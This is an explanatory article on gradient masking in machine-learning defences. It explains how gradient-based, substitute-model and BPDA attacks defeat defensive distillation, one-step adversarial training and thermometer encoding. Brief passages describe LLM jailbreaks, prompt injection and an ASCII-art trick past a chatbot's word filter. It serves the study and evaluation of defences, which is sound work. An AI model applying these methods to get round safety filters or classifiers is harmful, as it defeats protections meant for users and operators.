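# Gradient masking as a defence against adversarial prompts, and the attacks that work without gradients

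## What a gradient tells an attacker, and what masking it changes

An attacker who has a copy of a machine-learning model can usually calculate its gradient, which measures how each small change to an input changes the output, and use it to push the input towards an error. In some models and defences the gradient is masked, meaning that it is zero, noisy or points the wrong way, but the same inputs often still cause errors. Researchers first described this problem in image classifiers in the mid-2010s. It has since come up again with the large language models behind chatbots, whose owners want to know whether masking the gradient makes an attacker less dangerous.

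### Adversarial inputs

OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) defines an adversarial example as an input that an attacker has designed to make a model make a mistake. The usual illustration is a photograph of a panda. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed the numbers that encode the picture by 0.007 each, about the smallest difference an 8-bit image can record. The classifier GoogLeNet then labelled the panda a gibbon, though a person sees no difference between the two pictures.

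Goodfellow (2018) remarked that the field has no standard definition of an adversarial example. Work on images mostly uses a narrow one. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, require an adversarial image to be close to the original by some measure of distance and to be misclassified. OpenAI's definition doesn't require closeness, so it better fits language models, where an attacker can type anything.

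An adversarial prompt is an input written or optimised to make a generative model do what its developer trained or instructed it not to do. In a jailbreak, a user gets the model to comply with a request it should refuse. In a prompt injection, someone plants instructions in a web page or document, and the model reads them and follows them instead of doing its user's task. Neither requires any mathematics. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) mentions chatbots that refuse a request containing a forbidden word but answer it when the user draws the word as a picture made of typed characters.

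### Loss, gradient and step

Attackers who use mathematics begin by choosing a loss, a number that falls as the attack gets closer to working. For a language model, the loss might be the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to a compliant reply. It is about 4.6 when that probability is 1% and about 0.7 when it is 50%. For an image classifier, the loss might be the probability of the correct label.

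The gradient lists how fast the loss changes as each part of the input changes. A colour photograph of 200 by 200 pixels consists of 120,000 numbers, so its gradient has 120,000 entries. From each entry, an attacker can read which way to change one number and how much that change affects the loss. Software that trains neural networks can already compute the whole list by running the model once forwards and once backwards.

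The simplest attack takes a single step. Goodfellow and his co-authors called theirs the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

Here x is the original input, y its correct label, θ the model's weights and J the loss that training tried to minimize. The attacker wants to increase J, so the attacker's loss is −J. The sign function keeps only the sign of each entry in the gradient, so every number in the input moves by the same small amount ε.

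Goodfellow and colleagues used a linear model to explain why such tiny changes matter. The model multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results. If there are n numbers and the weights have average magnitude m, a step along the signs shifts the total by εmn. The effect therefore grows with n, even though no number changes by more than ε. Random noise of the same size does very little because its positive and negative effects tend to cancel. On a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s, the sign step with ε = 0.25 (on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1) raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. For a linear model, the step is also provably the worst change within the limit. Deep networks are not linear, but they behave linearly enough for the step to work. At the same ε, one network for handwritten digits misclassified 89.4% of the altered images.

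An iterative attack takes many smaller steps. After each one, the attacker recomputes the gradient at the new point and, if the input is further from the original than permitted, pulls it back to the limit. The standard version is projected gradient descent. It takes more computation than a single step but usually finds much more damaging inputs, because a direction that works at the start may work poorly a little further on. Gomes (2022), in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, attacked an ordinary image classifier both ways under the same distance limit. Its accuracy fell from 97.5% to 43% under the single step and to zero under 25 iterations.

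The gradient is a rougher guide for attacks on text than for attacks on images, even before any defender interferes with it. As NIST points out, language is a discrete domain, so an attacker can't change a word slightly the way they can brighten a pixel. Gradient attacks on language models therefore use the gradient to rank possible replacements for pieces of the prompt, and the attacker runs the model on the promising ones to see which lower the loss.

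### What the attacker can see

All of this assumes white-box access, meaning the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has this access. The assumption is unrealistic for a model that a company keeps on its own servers, but researchers still make it because a defence that holds against the best-informed attacker should also hold against the rest.

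An attacker with score access can send queries and see probabilities or confidence scores, but not gradients. The attacker can still estimate the gradient by trial. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) gives a basic method, which is to change one input number by a small amount h, divide the resulting change in the loss by h, and repeat for each number. For the 200-by-200 photograph, estimating one gradient this way takes 120,001 queries, whereas someone with the weights needs only a single forward and backward run. That ratio is a fair measure of how much secrecy hinders a naive attacker, but it overstates the protection against a skilled one, because better search methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries in total, according to NIST.

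With output-only access, the attacker sees only the text, label or refusal that the model returns. Some attacks on classifiers still work at this level by starting from an input that the model already gets wrong and moving along the boundary between two labels towards the original picture. A person typing jailbreaks into a commercial chatbot also has only the replies to work with. A black-box attack relies on either of these two levels of access and never on the target's own gradient.

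In a transfer attack, a kind of black-box attack, the attacker builds an adversarial input using the gradients of a substitute model they control, then uses that input on the target. Some attackers train the substitute on the target's answers, while others use several existing models and don't query the target until the input is ready.

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the particular defence it faces, and may or may not use gradients. A defence can stop every standard attack and still fail against an attacker who has read how it works. Athalye and colleagues point out that one working method is enough to show that a defence fails, whereas the defender has to show that no method succeeds.

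Studies report an attack success rate, the share of attempts or test requests on which the attack works, but they define success differently. With images, any wrong label usually counts, though some studies require a particular wrong label because confusing two similar breeds of dog is barely an error. With language models the rule can be crude. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) counts a success whenever the reply contains none of about thirty strings such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot", a rule taken from *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023). Under that rule, pure gibberish is a success, while a fully compliant reply is a failure if it contains the word "illegal", which is also on the list. Percentages from studies with different rules are not directly comparable.

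### Masked, robust or merely secret

*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) gave the name gradient masking to techniques that produce a model without useful gradients. Its example was a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels an input by finding the most similar item in its training data. The classifier's output stays constant over whole regions and then jumps, so an attacker has no slope to follow. Later authors distinguish masking that arises during training from obfuscated gradients, which are a necessary result of how a defence is built and come in three kinds.

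A thought experiment in *Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?* (Goodfellow and Papernot, 2017) shows the flaw in gradient masking as a defence. A classifier rates a picture as 99.9% airplane and 0.1% cat. Tiny changes to the picture shift these figures slightly, so an attacker can see which changes favour "cat". If the owner then makes the classifier output only its top label, "airplane", tiny changes no longer alter the output and the gradient carries no information. But the classifier still makes the same errors, because it still labels the same pictures as cats.

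Three situations are easy to run together at this point:

- A robust model has few adversarial inputs, or none within a given distance. Gomes measures robustness as the size of the smallest change that makes the model err, relative to the size of the image, averaged over the data. A defence improves it only by pushing the nearest error further away.
- A gradient-masked model may have as many adversarial inputs as before, and as near. An attacker who follows the gradient has trouble finding them.
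- A model with secret weights may have perfectly good gradients. Outsiders simply cannot compute them.

In strict use, gradient masking is the second of these. Secrecy is related because it rests on the same hope, that an attacker without the gradient will not find the model's errors. Papernot and colleagues made this link, noting that a defender may decline to publish the directions in which a model is sensitive, but an attacker can discover them by other means. Secrecy has practical merits that masking lacks. The owner of a hosted model can limit the number of queries and block suspicious ones, and Mucsányi and colleagues doubt that more than a handful of companies could train a substitute to mimic a model as large as GPT-3. However, an attacker often doesn't need a faithful copy, because a much cheaper substitute will do.

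Measurements clearly distinguish robust models from masked ones. Gomes trained classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, and attacked them by changing each pixel value by at most 8/255. The figures below are the classifiers' accuracy under attack. The last column is for a black-box attack, which uses the model's scores but not its gradients.

| How the classifier was trained | No attack | One gradient step | Iterated gradient steps | Scores only |
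|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 97.5% | 43.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| On examples from an iterative attack | 66.0% | 35.0% | 29.5% | 39.0% |
| On examples from a one-step attack | 71.0% | 77.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% |

The classifier in the middle row is moderately robust. It loses accuracy under every attack but never collapses, and the attacker with the gradient does better than the one without, as expected given the extra information. The classifier in the bottom row was more accurate under the attack in the second column than on clean photographs, but the other two attacks reduce its accuracy to almost nothing. Gomes plotted the training loss along the direction of the gradient for such models and found that it rises steeply close to the original image and falls again just beyond, so a full-length step overshoots the peak. An evaluator who ran only the one-step attack would have ranked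 this classifier far above the middle one.

The iterative attack got the bottom classifier to zero even though it uses gradients throughout. Masking depends on the method of attack, and Gomes argues for measuring it by degrees instead of treating it as present or absent.

### A worked example: rounding

As a toy example, suppose a filter reads two numbers, a and b, from each input, computes s = 2a − b, and blocks the input when s is below 1.15. An input that should be blocked has a = 0.6 and b = 0.3, so s = 0.9. The attacker can change each number by up to 0.1 and the input will still work for the attack.

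An attacker who knows the formula can compute the gradient directly. The score s rises by 2 for each unit of a and falls by 1 for each unit of b, so its gradient is (2, −1). The attacker's loss is −s, so they lower it by following the signs of this gradient, adding 0.1 to a and subtracting 0.1 from b. This gives (0.7, 0.2), where s = 1.4 − 0.2 = 1.2, and the input passes. Because the filter is linear, no other change within the limit raises s more.

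The defender now rounds both numbers to the nearest 0.1 before computing s. Moving a from 0.6 to 0.61 has no effect, because 0.61 rounds back to 0.6. The score now consists of flat regions with sudden jumps between them. The gradient is zero within each region and undefined at the jumps, so a gradient attack that starts at (0.6, 0.3), whether one-step or iterative, never moves. But rounding does not change 0.7 or 0.2, which are already multiples of 0.1, so (0.7, 0.2) still scores 1.2 and passes.

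One attacker finds it with a substitute, a filter of her own that computes 1.5a − 0.5b. The substitute is not a good copy, since it gives the original input 0.75 where the target gives 0.9. But the attack only requires the substitute's gradient to have the same signs as the target's. That gradient is (1.5, −0.5), so the signs are again plus and minus, and a step of 0.1 along them leads to (0.7, 0.2).

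Another attacker has no substitute but can read the target's scores. He tries each number 0.1 higher and 0.1 lower:

| Change | Input | Score |
|---|---|---|
| a up | (0.7, 0.3) | 1.1 |
| a down | (0.5, 0.3) | 0.7 |
| b up | (0.6, 0.4) | 0.8 |
| b down | (0.6, 0.2) | 1.0 |

All four inputs stay blocked, but the attacker can tell from the scores which changes help. Raising a increases the score, as does lowering b, and doing both gives the input (0.7, 0.2). He can also calculate the hidden gradient, which is (1.1 − 0.7) ÷ 0.2 = 2 for a and (0.8 − 1.0) ÷ 0.2 = −1 for b. This requires a step as coarse as the rounding. If he had tried changes of 0.01, all four scores would have been rounded to 0.9.

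Hiding the scores as well would hurt the attacker more than the rounding did. Four replies of "blocked" would not show him which direction to move, so he would have to try combinations of changes. Two numbers give only eight neighbouring points on the grid, exactly one of which passes, but ten numbers give 59,048 neighbours, so the number of queries needed for blind trial grows quickly.

The rounding has also made the filter slightly worse. Before it, an attacker moving along the signs had to change each number by more than 0.083 to get through. Now a change of just over 0.05 is enough. For example, (0.66, 0.24) rounds to (0.7, 0.2) and passes, but the original filter would have scored it 1.08 and blocked it.

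The defender could fix the filter without masking the gradient by dropping the rounding and raising the threshold from 1.15 to 1.25. The attacker could then calculate the gradient exactly and follow it to the best point within reach, but that point scores only 1.2, which is too low to pass. The drawback is that the filter would also block every harmless input that scores between 1.15 and 1.25.

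## 2014 to 2017: Flattened gradients in image classifiers and the first transfer attacks on them

The first defences that researchers found to mask gradients changed only how a classifier was trained, without adding a step like the one in the rounding example. This training made the classifier's gradients less useful to an attacker. In adversarial training, the defender generates adversarial images while the classifier is learning and trains it to label them correctly. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy made this fast enough to be practical in 2014 by generating the images with their one-step method. Defensive distillation followed in 2015 and needs no adversarial images.

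### Defensive distillation

A classifier computes a score for each class, called a logit, and its last layer turns the logits into probabilities with the softmax function:

Fᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σₗ exp(zₗ/T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of class i, Fᵢ is its probability, and the sum runs over all classes. T is the temperature, which is normally 1. Raising it brings the probabilities closer together, and lowering it pushes the largest one towards 1.

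Distillation began as a way to train a small network on the probabilities that a large one produces, so that the small one could run on a phone. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, kept the two networks the same size and used the procedure as a defence:

1. Train a network, the teacher, on the correct labels at a high temperature such as 100.
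2. Run the teacher on the training images at that temperature and record its probabilities. A badly written 7 might get 60% for "7" and 40% for "1".
3. Train another network of the same design, at the same temperature, to reproduce these probabilities.
4. Set the temperature of this distilled network back to 1 and put it to use.

The inventors wanted small gradients. Where the gradient is large, a small change to an image moves the output a long way, so they reasoned that a flatter function around each training image would be harder to attack. Differentiating the softmax gives the effect of pixel xⱼ on the probability of class i:

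∂Fᵢ/∂xⱼ = (1/T) · Fᵢ · Σₗ Fₗ (∂zᵢ/∂xⱼ − ∂zₗ/∂xⱼ)

Papernot and his co-authors argued from the factor 1/T that training at a high temperature makes the network less sensitive to its input. They supposed that the weights would keep this low sensitivity when the temperature went back to 1, but said this needed more formal analysis.

Their experiments seemed to support their claim. They used an attack that finds the pixels with the most influence on the output and changes up to 112 of them by a large amount, until the network gives a wrong label chosen by the attacker. On handwritten digits, distillation at T = 100 cut the attack's success rate from 95.89% to 0.45%, and on CIFAR-10 photographs the rate fell from 87.89% to 5.11%. Accuracy on unaltered images changed by less than 1.4 percentage points. Papernot and McDaniel (2016), in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, then tried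 the fast gradient sign method on digits, and its success rate dropped from 88.03% to under 1.5%.

Distillation did shrink the gradients. The number of CIFAR-10 test images with an average gradient smaller than 10⁻⁴⁰ rose from 8 of 10,000 without distillation to 7,908 with distillation at T = 100. The distillation paper also reported that robustness on digits rose almost ninefold, from 1.55% to 13.79% of the pixels. But that figure measures how many pixels the authors' own attack had to change, so it would rise just as much if the same errors remained and the attack got worse at finding them. The authors saw no obvious way for an attacker who knew about the defence to adapt to it, and did not expect it to start an arms race.

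### Why the attacks stalled

The argument from 1/T assumes that the logits stay the same, but they change during training. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, found that a network whose logits are divided by 100 learns logits about 100 times as large. The sum of the absolute values of an image's logits averaged 5.8 for an ordinary network and 482 for one distilled at T = 100. When the temperature returns to 1, these larger logits are no longer scaled down.

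Suppose the network has two classes and, during training at T = 100, gives the correct one a probability of 99%. The two logits must then differ by 100 × ln 99, or about 460. At T = 1, the same difference gives the wrong class a probability of about e⁻⁴⁶⁰, or roughly 10⁻²⁰⁰. The smallest positive number that ordinary 32-bit arithmetic can hold is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores the two probabilities as exactly 1 and 0. Each term in the formula above is either zero already or contains the product of two different classes' probabilities. Those products are now zero, so the whole gradient is zero. The logits still change with every pixel, but an attacker who differentiates the probabilities can't detect this.

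Carlini and Wagner undid this by dividing the logits by T again before they computed the gradient. With that and two smaller changes, the pixel-picking attack produced the chosen wrong label for 96.4% of digits and altered 36.4 pixels on average. Against an ordinary network, the same attack succeeded 86% of the time. Carlini and Wagner say this comparison isn't entirely fair, since they had adjusted the attack to suit distilled networks, but it gives no sign that distillation protected the network.

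An attacker could also have avoided the vanishing gradients by differentiating the logits instead of the probabilities. The original version of the pixel-picking attack does this, but it still failed on distilled networks because it treats a change in any logit as equally important, even for a class that has no chance of being predicted. The attack already had this flaw on ordinary networks, and distillation made it much worse by increasing the logits a hundredfold.

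In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), the same two researchers built stronger attacks around a loss that uses logits and weighs them sensibly:

f(x′) = max( max{zᵢ(x′) : i ≠ t} − zₜ(x′), −κ )

The class t is the wrong label the attacker wants. The loss falls as the logit of t rises relative to the highest logit among the other classes, and it stops falling once t leads by κ. The loss doesn't use the softmax, so saturated probabilities don't flatten its gradient. The attacks reached the chosen label on every distilled network and every image tested, under each of three measures of distance. Across temperatures from 1 to 100, the temperature had almost no correlation (−0.05) with the distance to the adversarial digits the attacks found.

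Distillation raised the average Euclidean distance that the attack needed from 1.76 to 2.2 on digits and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. This gain is much smaller than the fall in attack success from 95.89% to 0.45% suggests. The fast gradient sign method kept failing on distilled networks even after the attacker divided the logits by T, and the two researchers could not explain why.

This kind of numerical masking can arise even when nobody is trying to defend the model. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) describes classifiers for voting ballots that often reached total confidence in their outputs and had zero gradients as a result, which it traces to the limits of floating-point arithmetic. There too, using a different loss allows the attack to proceed.

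### Attacking through a substitute

Carlini and Wagner repaired the gradient of a network whose weights they had. An attacker who sees only the target's labels has nothing to repair, but can get a gradient from somewhere else. The black-box paper by Papernot and colleagues, the one that defined gradient masking, describes how:

1. Collect a few inputs of the right kind. For digits, the authors used 150 images from a standard test set and, in another run, 100 digits that they had drawn themselves on a laptop trackpad.
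2. Send each input to the target and record the label that comes back.
3. Train a substitute network on these labelled inputs.
4. For each input x, compute how the substitute's output for the recorded label changes with each pixel. These derivatives form one row of the substitute's Jacobian, the matrix of all such derivatives. Take their signs and create a new input by adding them to x, multiplied by a step λ of 0.1.
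5. Ask the target to label the new inputs, add them to the collection and train the substitute again. Repeat steps 4 and 5 several times.
6. Use the substitute's gradient to build adversarial examples, and submit them to the target.

The fourth step keeps down the number of queries. Moving along the Jacobian puts new inputs where the substitute's output is changing, and the target's labels for those inputs are the most informative about where it switches from one class to another. When new inputs came from adding random noise instead, the substitute failed to learn. Each round doubles the collection, so n starting inputs require n × 2^ρ queries after ρ rounds.

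To test this on models they could not inspect, researchers uploaded images of digits to three commercial services, each of which automatically trained a classifier on them. The classifiers identified 92% to 95% of ordinary digits correctly. The researchers then used the fast gradient sign method to change every pixel by 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Service | Substitute | Queries | Adversarial digits misclassified |
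|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMind | Neural network, starting from 150 test images | 9,600 | 84.24% |
| MetaMind | Neural network, starting from 100 hand-drawn digits | 6,400 | 78.72% |
| Amazon | Logistic regression | 800 | 96.19% |
| Google | Logistic regression | 800 | 88.94% |
| Google | Logistic regression, with refined sampling | 2,000 | 97.72% |

The paper gives 6,400 as the number of labelled samples for MetaMind, which fits starting with 100 hand-drawn images and doubling the set six times. The same doubling from 150 images gives 9,600. Amazon's service also returned probabilities, but the authors discarded them to keep to the assumption that the attacker sees only labels.

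These rates are high partly because the test was easy for the attacker. A change of 0.3 is far larger than the one that made a classifier label a panda as a gibbon, although people can still read the digits. Any wrong label counted as a success, and the attackers had little control over which one the classifier gave. As they increased the change, MetaMind's classifier came to label most of the digits as 4 or 8. *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016), a survey that Papernot and McDaniel wrote with two colleagues, lists this limited control as a general drawback of black-box attacks.

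The substitutes were mediocre classifiers. The one whose training started from hand-drawn digits got only 67% of test digits right, yet MetaMind's model misclassified 78.72% of the adversarial examples made with it. Copying a model exactly takes far more queries. Another team had needed 108,200 to recover the 2,225 parameters of one small network, whereas Papernot and his co-authors trained substitutes with more than 100,000 parameters using 2,000 queries. When they tested different substitute designs against a model they had trained themselves, between 43% and 76% of the examples transferred. Substitutes without convolutional layers (the layers that detect local patterns in an image) did worst.

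A rough copy can be good enough because, as in the filter example, the one-step attack uses only the signs of the gradient. The authors compared these signs between each substitute and the target over 10,000 digits, using a chi-square statistic that is larger the further two sets of signs are from independent. The statistic was at least 61,403 for the substitutes and 596 for a pair of random sign matrices. The signs agreed most often in the middle of the image, where the digit is. Substitutes that agreed less with the target also produced examples that transferred less well. This supports the explanation, but the authors offered it only as an intuition and left a formal treatment for later.

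### What transfer revealed about the defences

None of the three services offered defensive distillation, so Papernot and his co-authors trained distilled networks themselves, at temperatures of 5, 10 and 100. The fast gradient sign method failed when they applied it directly to a distilled network. They then ran it on a substitute trained in the ordinary way on the distilled network's labels, and the resulting examples fooled the distilled network at every temperature. The second attack worked better despite needing less access to the target, because distillation had flattened the target's gradient around the training points but the substitute had a normal gradient.

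*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* reached the same result without querying the target. The attack used a higher value of κ, a parameter in its loss, so that it continued until the attacker's own model gave the wrong label with high confidence. For nearly all examples to transfer, κ had to be about 20 between two ordinary networks and 40 from an ordinary network to a distilled one. Distillation therefore made transfer harder but did not prevent it. The paper recommended this procedure as a test for any new defence, including one that blocks gradients completely.

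Adversarial training had more mixed results. Papernot and his co-authors trained two networks on images of digits altered by a one-step attack, one with changes of 0.15 per pixel and the other with changes of 0.3. They then attacked each network directly and through a substitute model. The percentages below are attack success rates.

| Change in training | Change in attack | Direct attack | Substitute's examples on the target | Substitute's examples on the substitute |
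|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.3 | 10.12% | 38.54% | 94.91% |
| 0.15 | 0.4 | 43.29% | 71.25% | 99.75% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.91% | 1.31% | 93.55% |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 29.56% | 10.30% | 99.48% |

The network trained at 0.15 shows the pattern expected from gradient masking, because the transferred examples cause far more errors than the direct ones at both attack strengths. The network trained at 0.3 does not show this pattern. Under a change of 0.3, it errs on about 1% of examples from either source, although the transferred examples fooled the substitute 93.55% of the time. Under a change of 0.4, the direct attack succeeds about three times as often as the transferred one, as expected when the target's gradient is informative. A transfer attack finds errors that a masked gradient conceals, and it found few in this network, so at least some of the network's robustness was real. The extent is less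 certain because every figure in the table comes from the one-step attack, and an iterative attack might have found errors that both the direct and transferred versions missed.

*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* distinguished defences against infinitesimal changes to an image from defences against finite ones. It concluded that flattening the function in a tiny neighbourhood of each training image is gradient masking, which an attacker can get round by using a substitute model, while making the function correct over a sizeable neighbourhood is a defence. Goodfellow and Papernot, who both worked on the paper, described the masking in adversarial training and in distillation as accidental. Later work sometimes credits the term "gradient masking" to *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* instead.

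Papernot and McDaniel (2017), who had helped invent defensive distillation, accepted the criticism in *Extending Defensive Distillation*. They named transferred attacks and gradient masking as the defence's two failures and proposed a new version that leaves the temperature at 1. This version measures how unsure the first network is about each training image by running it repeatedly with some of its neurons switched off at random. The second network then learns to put uncertain images into an extra "outlier" class. On digits, direct and transferred attacks now had similar success, which suggests less masking. Accuracy fell from 98.41% to 97.28%, and one iterative attack still succeeded across a range of settings. Papernot and McDaniel called their evaluation preliminary and tested nothing larger than digits.

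### One-step training and its degenerate minimum

In early work on adversarial training, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy found that one adversarially trained network made slightly more errors on transferred examples than on examples built from its own gradient. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) explained why in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*.

Ideally, adversarial training finds a model h with a low loss L even on the worst input x′ within the permitted distance ε of each training image x. Finding that input takes many gradient computations per image, so for large datasets researchers replaced it with x_FGSM, the output of a single gradient step. Training then minimizes the average of L(h(x_FGSM), y), where y is the correct label. A sufficiently flexible model can minimize this average in two different ways. In the formulas below, h* is the trained model, and the maximum runs over all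 inputs x′ in which no pixel differs from x by more than ε.

Robust minimum: L(h*(x_FGSM), y) ≈ max L(h*(x′), y) ≈ 0

Degenerate minimum: L(h*(x_FGSM), y) ≪ max L(h*(x′), y)

At the robust minimum, no input within the limit causes a high loss, whereas at the degenerate minimum such inputs exist but the single-step attack misses them. Training doesn't favour the robust minimum, because it only measures the loss at x_FGSM. It can reach the degenerate minimum because the model's weights determine its gradient, which in turn determines the examples it trains on. A change in the weights that weakens the attack therefore lowers the training loss just as well as one that corrects an error. The paper compares this to reward hacking, in which an agent scores well on its formal objective through behaviour its designer didn't intend.

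They looked for the degenerate minimum in a version of the image classifier Inception v3 that Kurakin, Goodfellow and Samy Bengio had trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Its training examples came from a one-step attack that changes each pixel by up to 16/256 to push the image towards the label the model gives the lowest probability. The table compares this model with an ordinary Inception v3.

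| Measurement | Ordinary training | One-step adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Loss after one step, as a share of the loss an iterative attack reaches | 19% | 7% |
| Cosine similarity between the one-step and iterative changes | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| Average size of the gradient | 0.10 | 0.17 |

The cosine similarity is 1 when two changes point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. After adversarial training, the single step was almost unrelated to the direction that an iterative attack found. The last row shows that the gradient had not vanished, as it had with distillation. It was larger than before but pointed the wrong way, because sharp curves in the loss close to the original image hid the broader slope, as plots of the loss showed. Gomes later found the same shape in the one-step-trained classifier that collapsed under iterative attack.

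Kurakin and his co-authors had found that their model withstood one-step attacks. They also knew that iterative examples transfer poorly, so they concluded that attackers without access to the model could do it little harm. Tramèr and colleagues tested this by attacking the model with one-step examples computed on other networks. The model misclassified 26.6% of the examples built from its own gradient and 36.3% of those built on Inception v4, an undefended network. It misclassifies about 22% of unaltered photographs, so the direct attack added fewer than 5 percentage points of error, while the transferred attack added about 14. An evaluation that used only the direct attack would have missed most of this added error.

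Adversarial training did make Inception v3 somewhat more robust. Examples made on Inception v4 fooled the adversarially trained model 36.3% of the time, compared with 43.8% for the ordinary one. But the much larger improvement under direct attack, where the error rate fell from 69.6% to 26.6%, was mostly illusory. Examples made on the defended model were also weak against other networks. Inception v4 erred on 31.1% of them, compared with 39.2% of those made on the ordinary Inception v3. So training had not only taught the model to handle strong one-step examples but also left it with a gradient that no longer produced them.

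### A random first step

If the misleading curves lie close to the image, an attacker can move away from it before computing the gradient. Tramèr and colleagues did this with a small random step:

x′ = x + α · sign(N(0, I))

x_adv = x′ + (ε − α) · sign(∇J(x′, y))

N(0, I) stands for a list of independent random numbers, one per pixel, so x′ is the image with every pixel randomly moved up or down by α. The attacker then takes an ordinary gradient step from x′ with the remaining budget, ε − α. J is the training loss, as before. In the ImageNet tests, α was half of ε, and the step again went towards the least likely label.

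This attack still computes only one gradient. It raised the defended Inception v3's error rate from 26.6% to 64.8%, while an attack that used the gradient for both steps reached only 58.3%. A random first step therefore worked better on this model than one that followed the gradient. On a larger defended network, Inception ResNet v2, the random start was less effective, raising the error from 21.4% to 37.5%, compared with 41.6% for two gradient steps. Examples made with a random start also transfer less well, so the method mainly helps an attacker who has the weights.

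Training on the new attack did not solve the problem. A digit classifier trained on random-start examples classified more than 90% of them correctly, but its accuracy fell to 18% under a 20-step iterative attack.

### Ensemble adversarial training

Training on iterative attacks is one remedy, but it takes far more computation. Tramèr and colleagues proposed ensemble adversarial training, which needs less computation and makes some of the training examples independent of the current model's weights. The defender takes a few other networks that are already trained and keeps them fixed. For each batch of images, the program picks either the current model or one of the fixed networks and computes one-step examples on it. A flattened gradient in the current model doesn't weaken the examples from the fixed networks, so the model has to learn to classify them.

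The authors tested the result with 20 attacks transferred from networks that were not used in training. The table gives error rates on ImageNet, and the last column shows the rate under the most damaging of the 20 attacks.

| Network | Training | No attack | Direct one-step attack | Worst transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | Ordinary | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
| Inception v3 | Own one-step examples | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
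| Inception v3 | Ensemble | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | Ordinary | 19.6% | 50.7% | 44.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | Own one-step examples | 19.8% | 21.4% | 34.5% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | Ensemble | 20.2% | 26.0% | 27.0% |

The ensemble versions look less robust under direct attack but are more robust under transfer, and the gap between the two columns has nearly closed, as we would expect if the models mask gradients less. On Inception v3, the loss from a single step also recovered from 7% to 13% of the loss from the iterative attack.

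The method did well in its first public trial, a competition at the 2017 NIPS machine-learning conference in which entrants submitted attacks and defences without seeing each other's models. The ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2 came first of 70 defences in the opening round, classifying 95.3% of adversarial images correctly, compared with 89.9% for the runner-up. The organizers had chosen easy photographs, and the model classified 97.9% of the unaltered ones correctly. Its developers then published the weights, and most of the top entries in the final round built on them. The final winner, which added a step to remove adversarial noise, also averaged 95.3%, but its accuracy fell to 11.8% under some attacks. The entry with the highest worst-case accuracy randomly altered each image before passing it to the published network. It classified at least 53.6% of images correctly against every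 attack submitted, including some aimed directly at the published weights.

Ensemble adversarial training thus became a component of other defences against transferred examples. It never protected a model from attackers who have its weights. When such attackers used iterative or random-start attacks, the ensemble-trained networks did about as badly as the earlier one-step-trained model. The theoretical guarantee bounds the error only for future transfer attacks that are, on average, not much stronger than those used in training. The paper includes no tests of attackers who query the target, but it points out that anyone who can read the target's confidence scores could estimate the gradient from them and then apply the random-start attack.

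## 2018 to 2024: Defences that break the gradient by design, and attacks that rebuild it

Once researchers began routinely testing new defences with iterative attacks, designers produced classifiers on which those attacks stalled. Many of the new defences added a step before or inside the classifier, such as converting pixels to a coarse code, altering the image at random or running a long clean-up procedure. Distilled and one-step-trained networks had masked their gradients by accident during training, but the added step made masking unavoidable. Athalye and colleagues called the result obfuscated gradients and distinguished three kinds. A shattered gradient is missing or incorrect. A stochastic gradient changes at random from one run to the next. A vanishing or exploding gradient shrinks to nothing or grows out of control as it passes back through a long computation.

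For each kind, they described an attack that rebuilds a usable gradient. These attacks need the model's weights and follow an approximate gradient, so they are not black-box.

### Shattered gradients: thermometer encoding

Thermometer encoding replaces each colour value x, a number between 0 and 1, with a row of l zeros and ones:

τ(x)ₖ = 1 if x > k/l, and 0 otherwise

With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Buckman and colleagues invented the encoding to break the nearly linear behaviour that Goodfellow and his co-authors had blamed for adversarial examples. But it also removes the gradient, as rounding did in the filter example, because changing 0.66 to 0.67 leaves the code unchanged.

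Athalye and colleagues attacked it with Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). Software computes a gradient in two passes, a forward one that works out the network's output and a backward one that multiplies derivatives from the output back to the input. BPDA keeps the real defence on the forward pass and puts a smooth stand-in on the backward pass. If the defence is a clean-up step g that changes the image only a little, the stand-in can be the identity function, whose derivative is 1:

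∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at g(x)

Here f is the classifier behind the clean-up step. On the rounding filter, this recovers the hidden gradient (2, −1).

For thermometer encoding, the stand-in is a ramp:

τ̂(x)ₖ = min(max(x − k/l, 0), 1)

Rounding each of these values up gives the real code. (The paper prints this as rounding down, which would produce zeros.) At x = 0.66 the ramp has a slope of 1 at the six levels below x and 0 at the rest, so the attacker estimates a pixel's effect by adding up the network's derivatives for those six entries. The estimate is slightly wrong at every step, so the attack needs more iterations than usual. Using the ramp on both the forward and backward passes works much less well, because the attacker is then attacking a different network.

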